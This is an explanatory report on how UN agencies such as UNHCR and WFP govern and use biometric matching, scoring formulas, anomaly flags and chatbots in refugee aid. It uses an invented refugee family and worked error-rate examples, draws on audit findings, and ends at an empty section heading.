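# How the United Nations and other international organizations govern their own use of AI

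## Which organizations are these, and what kinds of AI do they run?

An international organization is a body that states create through a treaty or similar act. It has its own legal personality, so it can hire staff, sign contracts and own property in its own name. The best-known example, the United Nations, is more like a group of several dozen bodies than a single employer. These bodies have separate heads, budgets and computer systems, and no single person can order all of them to switch off a program.

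The Secretariat, the UN's own civil service, is at the centre. The Secretary-General runs it, and the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, approves its budget and bills the members for it. The General Assembly also set up the UN's funds and programmes to do particular jobs. The World Food Programme (WFP), which it created jointly with the UN's food and agriculture agency, hands out food and cash. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, registers and protects people who have fled their countries. Each has its own head. WFP answers to an Executive Board of 36 states, and UNHCR answers to an Executive Committee of more than a hundred.

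Specialized agencies are more independent of the UN. The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own founding treaty, members and assembly, and only an agreement links it to the UN. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which keeps the main list of UN work on AI, was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN. The World Bank is also formally a specialized agency, though each state's votes there depend on its share of the capital. The heads of all these bodies meet in the Chief Executives Board (CEB), where they can agree on common policies. The CEB's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), written by a task force of UN managers, describes the system as decentralized and identifies a risk that agencies will duplicate each other's work.

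Some organizations outside the UN system run similar technology. They include INTERPOL, which connects national police forces, the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals under its own treaty, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is unusual because private citizens founded it under Swiss law and states only later gave it tasks by treaty.

States formally direct these organizations through boards and assemblies. The people whose fingerprints and income details go into the systems have no vote on any of these boards. Among the states, those that pay have more say in practice than the rest. WFP and UNHCR depend almost entirely on voluntary contributions, and three donors supplied 60 percent of what UNHCR received in 2024, according to UNHCR's *Summary record* (2025) of a meeting with its member states. UNHCR's deputy head told the same meeting that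 donors were tying more of their money to specific purposes, which left the agency with less flexibility.

Treaties also give most of these organizations immunity from jurisdiction, which means that they still have legal duties, but nobody can sue them in a national court, and no national regulator can inspect or fine them, unless the organization consents.

### One household, four kinds of system

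The systems are of four kinds: biometric matching, scoring formulas, forecasting models and language-model assistants. In an invented example of how they are used together, Rahel, her elderly mother Letay and three children cross a border and reach a UNHCR registration office. An officer writes down their names and history, photographs them, and takes fingerprints and iris scans.

Biometric matching software reduces each image to a set of numbers and compares it with the sets already on file. It scores how alike two images are, and staff see a match if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. They can use the software to confirm a person's identity or to search the whole database for an earlier registration. The search finds nothing on Rahel's family, and the officer opens a new record.

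Some weeks later an interviewer asks how many people sleep in the room, whether any adult has work, what the roof is made of and what the family owns. The answers go into a scoring formula. The common type in aid work, the proxy means test, has roughly this shape:

estimated spending = a + b₁ × (household size) + b₂ × (working adults) + b₃ × (type of roof) + …

The weights (the b's) come from an earlier survey, in which researchers recorded these traits and actual spending for a sample of households. The estimate for Rahel's family falls below the cut-off for monthly cash payments, so WFP starts paying them.

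UNHCR also uses newer models that, like the scoring formula, put a mark on a person's record, but the mark indicates suspicion rather than poverty. In the document that sets out its approach to AI, UNHCR (2025) reports that it uses these models to look for irregularities in its registration, aid and resettlement data, partly to catch people who misstate their circumstances.

Rahel has no direct contact with the forecasting models, which estimate how many people will flee or go hungry, where and when. Staff use these estimates to decide where to send money and stock. In Somalia, where WFP cannot reach all six million people facing hunger, the UN says staff use the agency's hunger-tracking map to place supplies before conditions get worse. A bad forecast can leave a whole district short of aid, but nobody there could trace the shortage to a wrong decision about them as an individual.

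Language-model assistants write answers to questions asked in ordinary words, often using documents that the organization supplies. Many of them serve only staff. *UNifyHR* (2024), from the UN's shared computing centre, UNICC, describes a personnel chatbot that the centre developed with 13 agencies. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* includes a legal research assistant that UNHCR has been building for internal users. Other assistants serve refugees directly. Rahel asks one of these, on her phone, whether she has to tell anyone that the family is moving to a cheaper room in the next district. It replies that she does not, which is wrong in this country.

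Two months later, a routine search for duplicates matches Letay's worn fingerprints to another woman's record, so the household appears to have registered twice. A caseworker leaves a summons in the district where the family used to live. Nobody responds, and the payments stop without anyone having decided that the family should lose its income. Rahel knows only that her family's money has not arrived.

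Part of this chain is not what most people now call AI. A proxy means test is a regression, a technique that is much older than the computer, and a clerk could calculate the result by hand. It belongs in this discussion because, as with a neural network, Rahel needs to know which facts about her went in and how often the result is wrong, and to find someone with the power to overrule it.

Because the formula is an older technique, anyone who has its weights can redo the calculation and find a mistake, which nobody can do with a language model. The same inputs also always give the same answer. This helps only if the organization shows the weights to the family or at least to an independent reviewer. A policy that covers only machine learning leaves the formula out, so an organization could review its chatbot carefully without ever reviewing the calculation that determines who gets cash.

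### What the project counts measure

ITU has compiled a yearly list of the UN system's AI work since 2018. The edition for 2024, ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), lists 729 projects from 53 entities, up from 406 the year before. (The previous edition gave 408, and ITU has continued to use both figures.) In June 2026 the newest edition on the series page was still ITU's *UN Activities on AI Report 2024*. The count seems to have moved to an online database, which opened in December 2025 with over 750 initiatives, according to ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* (2025). A later briefing, ITU's *AI for Good* (2026), gives more than 785 initiatives from 55 entities.

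The way ITU collects its numbers does not support reading the rise from 406 to 729 as a near doubling in the use of AI. Each body writes its own chapter, and when seven bodies sent no update for *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024), ITU reprinted their old ones. ITU attributed some of the change between years to changes in personnel and in how much each body reported, and it states that the list is not meant to be exhaustive.

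Many of the entries are not systems. Among the projects of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, ITU lists a journalism handbook with the status "ongoing" and an end year of 2023. The next entry is a framework for arts education, listed because it mentions AI twice. One of UNHCR's entries is a finished research project with the University of Amsterdam, with the technology given as "not applicable". The online database, the UN AI Resource Hub, has similar problems. Its home page has featured an activity listed under the Food and Agriculture Organization with a description of an ITU training project.

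The opposite error, making a widely used system look minor, matters more. A system that affects millions of people can take up one line. According to the contents list of the 2024 edition, the World Bank Group's chapter runs to 54 pages and UNESCO's to 34, while the chapter for WFP, the world's largest humanitarian organization, runs to five. Judged by length alone, WFP would appear to make little use of AI. The entries give the department, status, partners and relevant development goals, but the standard fields don't cover how many people a system affects or how many decisions staff make with its help.

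In 2024, a task force of the UN Chief Executives Board merged several existing lists, removed the duplicates and counted 716 projects from over 50 entities. The Board called this "only a sample snapshot". The total is close to ITU's, but ITU's list was one of the sources, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The counts do establish that nearly every part of the UN system does some kind of AI work, and that more of it is reported each year. They don't measure how many families like Rahel's a machine has scored or flagged.

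A single organization's own account can be more informative, but it can leave unclear which systems are already in use. UNHCR describes some two dozen uses, from invoice processing to displacement forecasts. It introduces nearly all of them as things it "is designing and developing" or "designing, building and deploying", and the descriptions switch between present and future tense. It is fairly clear that the checks for irregular data are already running, but much less clear that the assistants for refugees are.

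### Fewer staff, more software

Funding and staff cuts, which create pressure to automate, are easier to document than the amount of automation. UNHCR spent about $5 billion a year between 2021 and 2024 and $3.8 billion in 2025. Its staff fell by about a quarter, from 19,500 in December 2024 to 14,500 in 2025. These figures come from *Audit of arrangements for fraud prevention, detection and response* (2026) by the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN's internal auditor. By late August 2025, donors had covered about 31 percent of UNHCR's $10.6 billion budget for the year, and its deputy head warned member states that up to 11.6 million people could lose direct support.

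The workload did not shrink to match. UNHCR interviews and registers about 100,000 refugees a month. It also conducts some 25,000 interviews a year, lasting three hours on average, for refugee status determination, the procedure that decides whether a person is legally a refugee. The agency writes of "resource-constrained environments" and presents AI as a way to replace certain manual tasks. It expects AI assistants for staff to bring efficiency gains of 10 to 30 percent, and thinks automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 hours a year in status interviews. WFP (2025) has similar aims for its 2025 to 2027 strategy, which is meant to stretch resources and speed up the response in the field.

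These are hopes, and UNHCR's appear in a document that ends by asking donors to pay for the tools. At around 1,800 working hours a year, the 25,000 hours in the transcription figure equal about 14 full-time jobs, compared with the 5,000 that have gone. New systems also cost money. According to UNHCR's record of the meeting, the UN's external auditors told member states that the cost of the agency's programme to modernize its business software had risen from $75.6 million to $118.9 million, with higher running expenses afterwards. The cuts seem to have made an existing plan more urgent, since that programme dates from 2020 and UNHCR was already using predictive models before the money ran short.

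The staff reductions have also left fewer people to carry out checks. A quick internal review in 2025 concluded that the reductions had weakened UNHCR's controls against fraud. OIOS found that the separation of duties (the rule that one person should not both approve a transaction and carry it out) had weakened, and that some temporary replacements lacked the capacity to review transactions independently. OIOS itself took a 20 percent budget cut for its UNHCR work, left nine posts empty and cancelled three country audits. In Rahel's case, the 5,000 may well have included the caseworker who knew Letay by sight and would have seen at once that the two records belonged to different women.

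## How does biometric registration decide who is who?

The match that cost Rahel's family its payments began at registration, where an officer interviews the family and looks at any identity papers it has brought. *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*, a brief from the research firm Caribou, explains that many refugees have no papers and that agencies register them anyway. For these families, biometrics only allow UNHCR to recognize a person who returns, and cannot prove that person's name. If Letay had given a false name at registration, her fingerprints would tie her to it as firmly as they would to her real name.

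### From a finger to a template

The interview answers go into proGres, UNHCR's main database of registered refugees and asylum-seekers and their case histories. The images go into a linked system, the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS), which UNHCR finished developing in February 2015. *Biometric Identity Management System* (2016), a set of slides from Accenture, the consulting firm that adapted the system for UNHCR, explains how BIMS works.

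Each enrolment station captures ten fingerprints, two irises and a face. A server in the local office turns the images into templates, the sets of numbers that the software compares. A fingerprint template typically records where the ridges end or split and which way they run. Two captures of the same finger never give quite the same template, because skin stretches, sweats and picks up dirt, so the software scores how similar two templates are and compares the score with a threshold.

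The local server first searches its own office's records. It then passes the enrolment to a central server, which searches UNHCR's global collection. The central server sends suspected duplicates back to the relevant office for staff to settle, a step known as adjudication. Offices with no connection can enrol people but can search only their own records, so someone who registered in another country a month earlier would look like a new arrival.

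### One comparison or ten million

Confirming an identity takes far fewer comparisons than searching the database. In a verification, a person first claims an identity, usually by handing over a card, and the software compares their biometrics with the one record for that identity. At food distributions in Kenya, a system that UNHCR and WFP introduced in 2013 checks a ration card's barcode and the holder's fingerprints against the stored data, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. In a search, nobody claims an identity, so the software compares the new templates with every record.

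Biometric registration spread faster than biometric identity checks at food distribution. Biometric Update's *UNHCR update shows progress toward biometric refugee registration commitment* reported that by 2018 UNHCR used biometrics in 62 countries, but for food distribution in only eight.

Sam Jefferies, who managed the rollout of BIMS, told SecureIDNews' *UN biometric system streamlines relief to refugees* that one finger or one eye is enough to "accurately and undeniably" identify someone. That may be close to the truth for a verification with a clean fingerprint. It is much less safe for a search, because a search involves so many comparisons. Let f be the false-match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, and let N be the number of records. If the comparisons are independent, then:

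chance of at least one false match in a search = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f (when N × f is small)

Suppose that f is one in a billion and the database holds 10 million records. (The real database held about 8.5 million in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UN biometrics program for refugees spreads through Africa and into Asia*.) N × f is then 0.01, so about 1 percent of searches would match the newcomer to a stranger. At UNHCR's 100,000 registrations a month, that is about 1,000 people a month. If the database doubled in size, that number would double too, even with the same software. In a verification, the same software would accept the wrong person once in a billion attempts.

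These rates are invented, and the real ones could be far better or worse. Combining several fingers with two irises can push f well below one in a billion. Poor images give the software less detail to distinguish people.

In a four-week pilot, according to Accenture, staff enrolled 16,849 refugees and the software flagged 314 cases for adjudication. Comparing every pair in a group that size takes about 142 million comparisons. At one error per billion comparisons, roughly one such pilot in seven would produce a false match.

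Most of the difference comes from small children. Of the 314 cases, 91 percent involved children aged three or under. The scanners could get no fingerprints from 96 percent of children that age and no iris image from 86 percent, so the software probably had little more than a face to work with. The capture rates imply that the pilot included about a thousand of these children, so there was more than one case for every four of them. UNHCR's usual coverage figure counts only refugees over five. Rahel's youngest child has to be identified mainly through the link to her mother's record.

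That leaves about 28 cases among older children and adults. Accenture did not report how many of these people really had registered twice, so the pilot's false-match rate for this group is unknown.

A reviewer can reject most false matches by comparing the photographs, names and families on the two records. If each review takes 15 minutes, 1,000 cases a month would take 250 hours, which is less than two full-time jobs across the whole agency. Cases like Letay's, where the two women are about the same age and the photographs are poor, take longer because staff have to find her and talk to her.

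### When the machine misses a match

The software can also fail to recognize someone who is on file. If this happens during a search for duplicate registrations, the person is registered twice, which costs the agency money. The same error at a food counter denies a person food they are entitled to.

In the pilot, 12 percent of refugees aged four and over had only low-quality fingerprints, and 1 percent had none that the scanner could capture. Iris scans worked better, with 98 percent of this group having at least one good scan. Age and manual work wear down the ridges on fingers, so the failures probably affect mostly old people and labourers. Dust, glare and low light cause more failures. Caribou reports that refugees in Kakuma, a large camp in Kenya, have complained repeatedly that the machines do not consistently recognize them and that their cash comes late. At an illustrative failure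 rate of 2 percent, a distribution for 50,000 people would leave 1,000 unrecognized, and many would be the same people each month.

A stricter matching threshold means fewer strangers match each other, but more people fail to match their own record. No threshold removes both errors. Setting the threshold for the registration search is a policy decision, even if an engineer makes it, because it determines how many honest families UNHCR suspects for each duplicate it catches.

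### Paying by iris, by card or from a list

In Jordan, UNHCR extended iris recognition from registration to payment. A refugee looks into a camera on a cash machine, without a card or PIN, and the machine pays out once the software has found the matching record. WFP brought a similar method to supermarket checkouts in the camps. The supplier, IrisGuard, also makes a phone with the same function, which UNHCR distributed in Iraq in 2023, according to Caribou. Nobody can steal or sell an iris the way they can a card. But without a card to identify the record, the software has to search for it, so every withdrawal carries the risk of a search error. Someone too ill to travel also can't send a neighbour with a card to collect the money.

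WFP runs its own platform, SCOPE, which stores identities, tracks what each household should receive and sends payment instructions to banks and shops. WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) reported that the platform held 63.8 million identities in November 2020. WFP was actively managing 20.2 million of them, and data for the other two thirds or so remained in the system.

SCOPE does not always involve biometrics. Some recipients get a card that shopkeepers read with a special device. By the time of the audit, people had used 3.2 million of these cards, and 58 percent of the cards relied mainly on a fingerprint. Another 32.5 percent used a PIN, so WFP was already paying about a million card holders without a biometric check at the till. The rest used an iris scan, a printed code or a photograph.

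WFP's Building Blocks platform can find duplicate payments without biometrics. Each aid agency submits a list of the people it intends to pay, and the platform compares the list with other agencies' aid records. It can match people by an identifier such as a tax number instead of the fingerprints used in BIMS. The agency can then make or cancel each payment.

The best-known result comes from Ukraine, where agencies began using Building Blocks in May 2022 alongside a tool that the Estonian Refugee Council had built within days of the invasion. By the end of 2024, the systems had prevented an estimated $207 million in duplicate payments, according to the Ukraine Cash Working Group's *Ukraine CWG Data Management* (2025). In the group, which coordinates cash aid in the country, 63 organizations took part in the checks. Other kinds of cash and voucher aid, which were included from 2024, accounted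 for a further $23 million.

The group gives the total but not the calculation. Given how the platform works, the number is most likely the sum of payments that agencies had planned and then withheld after finding an overlap. If so, it is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate, because it would include payments that agencies stopped by mistake and duplicates that they might have caught by other means. A duplicate also does not imply fraud. In the first months of a war, a family may sign up with several agencies because it does not know which will pay.

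Some duplicates still got through in the Ukraine response. OIOS found that UNHCR had paid $2.23 million to 2,505 households that other agencies had also paid, according to The Geneva Observer's *Buying and Spending in a Country at War*. That is about half a percent of the $448 million UNHCR spent on the cash programme in 2022, and the auditors called the checks largely successful. In addition, 154 people had registered in more than one UNHCR operation.

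Ukraine is a favourable case for registration without biometrics, because most people there have a state-issued number. Letay crossed a border without papers, and for people in her position, fingerprints and iris scans may be the only records that can be compared. This is the best argument for biometrics in refugee registration, but it is much weaker in a country where almost everyone has an official number.

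### Flags on unusual records

A biometric search cannot catch a family that registers once and misstates its circumstances, so UNHCR uses the anomaly detection models mentioned earlier to look for these cases. Such models generally learn what most records look like and score how far a given record departs from that pattern. UNHCR considers its registration interviews a reasonable safeguard, but expects the models to detect irregularities in real time. It also accepts that some duplication is unintentional.

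UNHCR describes what the models are for but gives no error rates, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 records contain a false statement, and the tool flags 90 percent of those records and 5 percent of the honest records.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest records | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

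Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15 percent, are correct. The tool catches nine out of ten false records, but honest families outnumber the others by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If the tool flagged 1 percent of honest records instead of 5, about 48 percent of flags would be correct. With the original tool, the share would be about 49 percent if 5 percent of records were false instead of 1.

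The value of a flag depends on how common false statements are. UNHCR can learn this only by checking a random sample of records, including ones the tool did not flag. If staff investigate only flagged families, they will miss any false statements in other families' records, and the tool will seem better than it is.

Such a model also tends to flag unusual families as irregular. In a camp where most households have two parents, it could flag a grandmother, a mother and three children with no adult man. The harm depends on what happens after the flag. If a caseworker asks one more question, 4,950 honest families lose an hour, but if UNHCR holds their payments until someone has time to ask, they lose their income.

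### What auditors found in the databases

Even a correct match leads only to a record, and the record may be wrong. This is where auditors have found most to criticize.

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) looked at UNHCR's Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS) first, in 2016, at headquarters and in five field locations. OIOS's *Internal audit in the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2017) described BIMS as fully operational and potentially of significant benefit. But UNHCR still needed a stronger strategy for the global rollout, more guidance for country offices and operational guidelines on protecting personal data. UNHCR was already collecting fingerprints by then, and Accenture counted 385,000 people enrolled by September 2015. OIOS made six recommendations, and its public entry for *Audit of the Biometric Identity Management System* (2016) shows four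 as implemented.

proGres had more basic problems. OIOS's *Internal audit in the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2025) acknowledged that the database played a key role, but found that country operations used it inconsistently and that its data had problems with accuracy, completeness and validity. These problems increased the risk of errors and fraud. Auditors also found unauthorized changes to registration records and people who appeared more than once, including in Kenya. UNHCR's operation in Afghanistan was still using several temporary systems from the emergency phase and had not moved to proGres or BIMS. The public entry for OIOS's *Audit of the use of the Profile Global Registration System* (2024) lists eight important recommendations and shows none as implemented, although such entries may be out of date.

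Better matching software can reduce false matches, but it does not prevent unauthorized changes to records. If someone alters the size of Rahel's household in proGres, the scanner will still identify her correctly, but she will receive the wrong amount.

WFP's auditors rated the management of SCOPE "partially satisfactory", with major improvement needed. They found that SCOPE protected privacy and controlled access better than other platforms, and every country office they contacted saw benefits in using it. But staff running the programmes could change the built-in controls or switch them off when the controls hindered their work. Country offices also ran different versions of the registration app, so the minimum checks varied. Many had adopted SCOPE with too little preparation, which caused data problems that WFP was still trying to fix.

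A newer part of SCOPE extends these checks from cash to food. WFP began building it in August 2023, two months after suspending food aid across Ethiopia over allegations that people were diverting the aid. The software is meant to track food from the warehouse to the recipient, whose identity staff can confirm biometrically. By June 2025, WFP had completed the rollout only in Ethiopia and was working on it in 17 other countries, according to its *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025).

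The auditors found that location data in the new software didn't match the data in the systems it connects to, which made the food harder to track. WFP had also not yet defined how staff should compare what each household was due with what it received. Rahel's fingerprint can confirm that she came to the distribution point, but not that she left with a full ration.

### Fraud control, consent and fallbacks

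In 2018, the Ugandan government and UNHCR checked every refugee in the country biometrically, and the number registered fell by 20 percent, according to WFP's (2023) audit of its work there. This presumably saved food for people who were really there. Such a fall can include people who had died, gone home, moved to a city or missed the check, so it does not mean that a fifth of the refugees were frauds. Afterwards, the partners to the plan still saw risks in how people got onto the register.

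It is harder to show that refugees freely agree to the scans. UNHCR's position, as quoted in Biometric Update's *UNHCR reaches 7.2M biometric records but critics express concern*, is that refusing biometrics "based on legitimate grounds" does not change a person's right to international protection. It is unclear from this who judges the grounds, and the right to protection does not guarantee cash assistance. In the same article, Dragana Kaurin, founder of the Localization Lab, called the setting an "inherently coercive environment" in which people often consent without adequate information. Kaurin had interviewed asylum-seekers in Europe, so this is only indirect evidence about a camp, but someone there who needs food that week is unlikely to be under less pressure.

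In 2017, WFP's own auditors reported that recipients had not given informed consent to the use of their data, according to an article by the news agency IRIN reposted by Above Whispers (2018). Staff and partners had sometimes collected more data than they needed, and one partner had recorded people's religion. All this went against WFP's policy. Management welcomed the findings in its reply, *Management comments to the internal Audit of Beneficiary Management* (2018), and cited its "well-defined policy and guidance frameworks" on data protection among its achievements.

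According to an evaluation of digital technology at WFP, the agency was shifting risks onto the people it serves and not giving them a meaningful part in technology choices. In 2023, WFP's auditors found that a privacy risk review under way in Uganda left out the refugee operations, which are the ones that use biometrics.

Consent means little unless people can get the aid another way. SCOPE's PIN cards show that an alternative is technically possible, at least for payments, but people can share or sell a PIN, and PINs don't help find duplicates at registration. An agency could reasonably decide that the search for duplicates is necessary and make it compulsory. It should then openly justify the requirement as fairness to other recipients, rather than treat a hungry person's signature as permission.

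WFP kept delivering aid when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted its biometric checks, but with weaker control over who received it. In Uganda, it suspended the checks in March 2020 and did not restore them in all the refugee settlements until November 2022, yet it assisted 1.3 million refugees there in 2022. WFP (2021) found that in another country where the scans had stopped, most food recipients were still on offline lists at the end of the audit period, and staff could not search for duplicates or verify who was collecting food. It is unclear how much aid was misdirected as a result.

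Agencies can keep using biometric scans while planning for errors. BIMS can hold ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph for each adult, so staff could have checked Letay's other fingerprints and her irises before concluding that two records belonged to the same person. They could also have kept paying until someone had spoken to her. If she had registered twice, UNHCR and WFP would have lost a few weeks of one household's aid.

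## How do formulas and models decide who receives aid?

An agency with a clean register still has to choose which people on it to help, because it rarely has the money to help them all. WFP distinguishes between targeting, or selecting the people who qualify for a programme, and prioritization, or deciding who among them receives aid when funds run short. By October 2025, WFP had about a third of the money its country plans required, according to WFP (2026), an evaluation of how the agency chose recipients between January 2019 and May 2025. A family that gets nothing usually can't tell whether it failed to qualify or the money ran out. Anyone judging a formula has to separate these two causes, because a better formula can correct bad selection but can't make up for a lack of funds.

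### Place, category, neighbours or score

The quickest way to choose who receives aid is by place. WFP commonly works in areas that analysts put in phase 3 or higher on a five-phase scale of food insecurity, and it limits itself to phases 4 and 5 when it has to cut further. Each phase describes a whole area, so this method misses hungry families in districts that are doing better on average.

Agencies can also choose recipients by category, such as all refugees in a camp, or every household that has a disabled member or is headed by a woman. People can easily check whether they belong to a category, but many who belong are not especially poor. WFP's evaluators found that country offices sometimes used such categories without checking them enough against data on hunger or poverty.

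In community selection, residents or a committee name the households they consider neediest. WFP used this method most often for food and cash given without conditions. Neighbours know about debts and illnesses that surveys don't cover. But committee members may favour their relatives, and the evaluators found that some community consultations had no safeguards against this.

The last method is scoring, usually with a proxy means test. Many programmes mix methods. In Haiti, for instance, WFP combined names from a social registry with community checks.

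### Scoring Rahel's household

A proxy means test uses the weights that best predict household spending in a sample survey, as estimated by regression. Spending serves as the measure of poverty because few refugees have payslips. Staff then apply the weights to every household in the population and rank the results.

With invented weights, the estimate of monthly spending per person for Rahel, her mother Letay and the three children looks like this:

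| Trait | Weight | Rahel's household | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | $115 |
| Household members | −$9 each | 5 | −$45 |
| Working adults | +$25 each | 0 | $0 |
| Solid roof | +$15 | No | $0 |
| Mobile phone | +$5 | Yes | +$5 |
| Member over 60 | −$8 | Yes | −$8 |
| **Estimate** | | | **$67** |

With a cut-off at $70, the family qualifies by $3. If Rahel washes clothes one day a week and the interviewer counts her as a working adult, the estimate rises to $92 and the family loses its cash. The family could also lose it by moving to the cheaper room she asked the chatbot about, because a solid roof would raise the estimate to $82, even though she is moving because she can't afford the rent.

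The budget often determines the cut-off. An agency with money for 40,000 households can rank all households and set the cut-off after the 40,000th. If a donor then withdraws and the cut-off falls to $60, Rahel's family no longer qualifies, even though its circumstances haven't changed.

The weights also describe averages. Households with Rahel's traits may spend $67 per person on average, but some will spend $35 and others $110. All of them get the same score, so the score will be wrong for some of them even if their data is entered correctly.

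### Counting the mistakes

Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive aid but are left out. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who should not have qualified. Suppose that an agency can help 40,000 of 100,000 households and wants to reach the poorest 40,000:

| | Receives aid | No aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Other households | 12,000 | 48,000 | 60,000 |
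| Total | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The formula misses 12,000 of the 40,000 poorest households, an exclusion error of 30 percent. Of the 40,000 households that receive aid, 12,000 are not among the poorest, so the inclusion error is also 30 percent. The two errors are equal because the agency helps exactly as many households as it considers poor. A lottery for the same 40,000 places would leave out 60 percent of the poorest, twice the formula's rate.

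Now suppose the budget shrinks to cover 20,000 households, and 16,000 of the 20,000 households with the lowest scores belong to the poorest group. The inclusion error falls to 20 percent, while the exclusion error doubles to 60 percent, or 24,000 households. A perfect ranking would still have left out 20,000 of those households, and the formula's mistakes account for the other 4,000.

### The formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon

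Since 2016, UNHCR and WFP have used a regression to score Syrian refugees in Lebanon. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell et al., 2020) describes a version from 2018 and tests how often it was wrong. At that time, the scores guided more than $380 million a year in aid. Three of the paper's seven authors worked for UNHCR in Lebanon.

A standard proxy means test requires a visit to every household. The researchers tested whether the agencies could instead use data already in UNHCR's database, such as ages, family size, education, disability, district and past occupation. They linked 4,364 households from a spending survey to their UNHCR records and fitted the usual type of formula, which predicts the logarithm of spending per person, so each trait changes the estimate by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. They chose the weights with lasso, a type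 of regression that sets the weights of less useful traits to zero to avoid fitting quirks of the sample. A household counted as severely vulnerable if it spent less than $87 per person a month, a subsistence level the Lebanese government had calculated. About half of the surveyed households fell below it.

| Data and method | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records, lasso | 26.7% | 30.9% |
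| Household survey, lasso | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| Existing records, random forest | 23.1% | 39.1% |

The random forest, a more complex machine-learning method, left out fewer poor households, but mainly because it classified more households as below the line. Judging by the error rates, it would have approved about 63 percent of all households, compared with 53 percent for lasso, so the agencies would have needed a bigger budget to use it.

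Altındağ and colleagues consider the gap between records and survey statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals overlap, but that is a weak test. Going by the published intervals, the gap is about twice its standard error, so home visits probably helped a little. Their argument about cost is stronger. At $25 a visit, reaching 200,000 households would have cost $5 million. The same money could have added more than 2,300 families to the cash programme, about as many as the visits would have saved from wrongful exclusion. One extra question about housing, mainly whether a family lived in an apartment or a tent, would have closed most or all of the gap.

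The researchers also tested the formula on 521 households not used to build it, which interviewers visited in July 2018, about two months after the main survey. The error rates were 29 to 30 percent, slightly better than the 31 to 32 percent they had estimated for the same districts. The formula therefore performs about as well on new families as on the original sample, at least over a few months. Its accuracy was around the median for 85 anti-poverty programmes in developing countries. The review that compiled those programmes found that a quarter of them did worse than random allocation, so being near the median is a modest result.

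The mistakes also affected families well below the line. If the agencies helped half of all households and found everyone in the poorest tenth, that tenth would receive 20 percent of the aid. With the lasso formula it would receive 15.3 percent, which implies that nearly a quarter of the poorest tenth would get nothing. One likely reason is that the records covered people's occupations in Syria but not their current work in Lebanon, so losing a job in Beirut would not change a family's score.

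Lack of money probably left out more families than the formula did. In 2018, UNHCR's main cash programme supported about 33,000 families and a similar WFP programme about 23,000. The study's cost calculation puts the number of families in need at 110,000. Even a perfect formula would have left about half of them without monthly cash, although many received food aid instead.

### Same families, four different lists

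Different formulas can rank the same household differently. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much this affects families, also in Lebanon but with Lebanese households instead of refugees. In 2024, WFP had to cut a food programme from 58,501 households to 25,160. The evaluators randomly divided the households among four selection methods, and WFP kept the 43 percent of each group that its method ranked as most vulnerable.

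Three of the methods were proxy means tests. One predicted spending, another a score for the quantity and variety of food a household eats, and the third an index combining current food security with longer-term livelihoods. The fourth method was a simple categorical score that counted how many vulnerability criteria a household met.

Average food security and mental well-being were about the same in all four groups. Each group received the same amount of aid, so the averages could differ only if the families on some lists gained much more from it than the families on others.

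Most families kept or lost their food partly because of which method was chosen, a technical decision they had no say in. The evaluators worked out how each household would have fared under every method and found that 61 percent qualified under some but not others. The methods agreed on only the other 39 percent. Four unrelated lotteries that each picked 43 percent of households would have agreed on about 14 percent, so the methods measure something in common.

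The categorical score did worst, dropping more households with few assets, and the families it dropped were more likely to appeal. The evaluators recommend combining methods and giving priority to households that count as vulnerable under several methods. WFP has already tried this in new programmes in Lebanon.

Because the selection method was assigned by chance, the evaluators could also compare similar families who kept and lost their aid. After six months, those who had lost it ate less well, borrowed more and reported lower life satisfaction. Some effects faded within a year, but life satisfaction and trust in aid agencies stayed low. The most vulnerable families suffered most, which is a good reason to select accurately even if the averages look alike. The 960 households that received six months' notice fared no better, probably because they had too little money to save any.

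### What WFP knows about its own errors

Studies like the two from Lebanon are rare. WFP does not systematically collect data on inclusion or exclusion errors, and its 2026 evaluation notes that earlier audits and reviews had pointed this out. WFP had compared food insecurity among recipients and non-recipients in only one of the seven countries the evaluation examined, Jordan. It also lacked systematic evidence on what each selection method cost and how well it worked, and its offices rarely recorded why they had chosen a particular method.

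The evaluators nevertheless concluded that WFP's methods largely reach food-insecure people. They based this on documents, a staff survey, several hundred interviews and discussions with affected communities. The conclusion is plausible, but it would be true of almost any method in places where most people are hungry. A harder test is how many hungrier families a method misses.

The evaluators were more critical of how thinly WFP spread its food. More than 90 percent of its unconditional food rations in 2023 did not meet nutritional needs, and in 2024 the figure was still 80 percent. In its guidance, WFP now advises against rations below 70 percent of daily requirements, and under its strategy for 2026 to 2029 it aims to give more aid to fewer people. This should make the aid more effective for those who receive it, but it also makes selection errors more harmful, because a wrongly excluded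 family loses a larger ration.

In its *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026), WFP agreed to make country offices monitor both kinds of error. It set a September 2026 deadline for technical guidance and for a framework to correct the problems those offices find. It also agreed to explain its selection criteria to affected people, but only partly accepted a recommendation on appeals. It promised to keep enough targeting specialists, although according to the evaluation, funding cuts will abolish several adviser posts at headquarters in 2026 and close WFP's joint unit with UNHCR.

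### Four tiers in Kakuma

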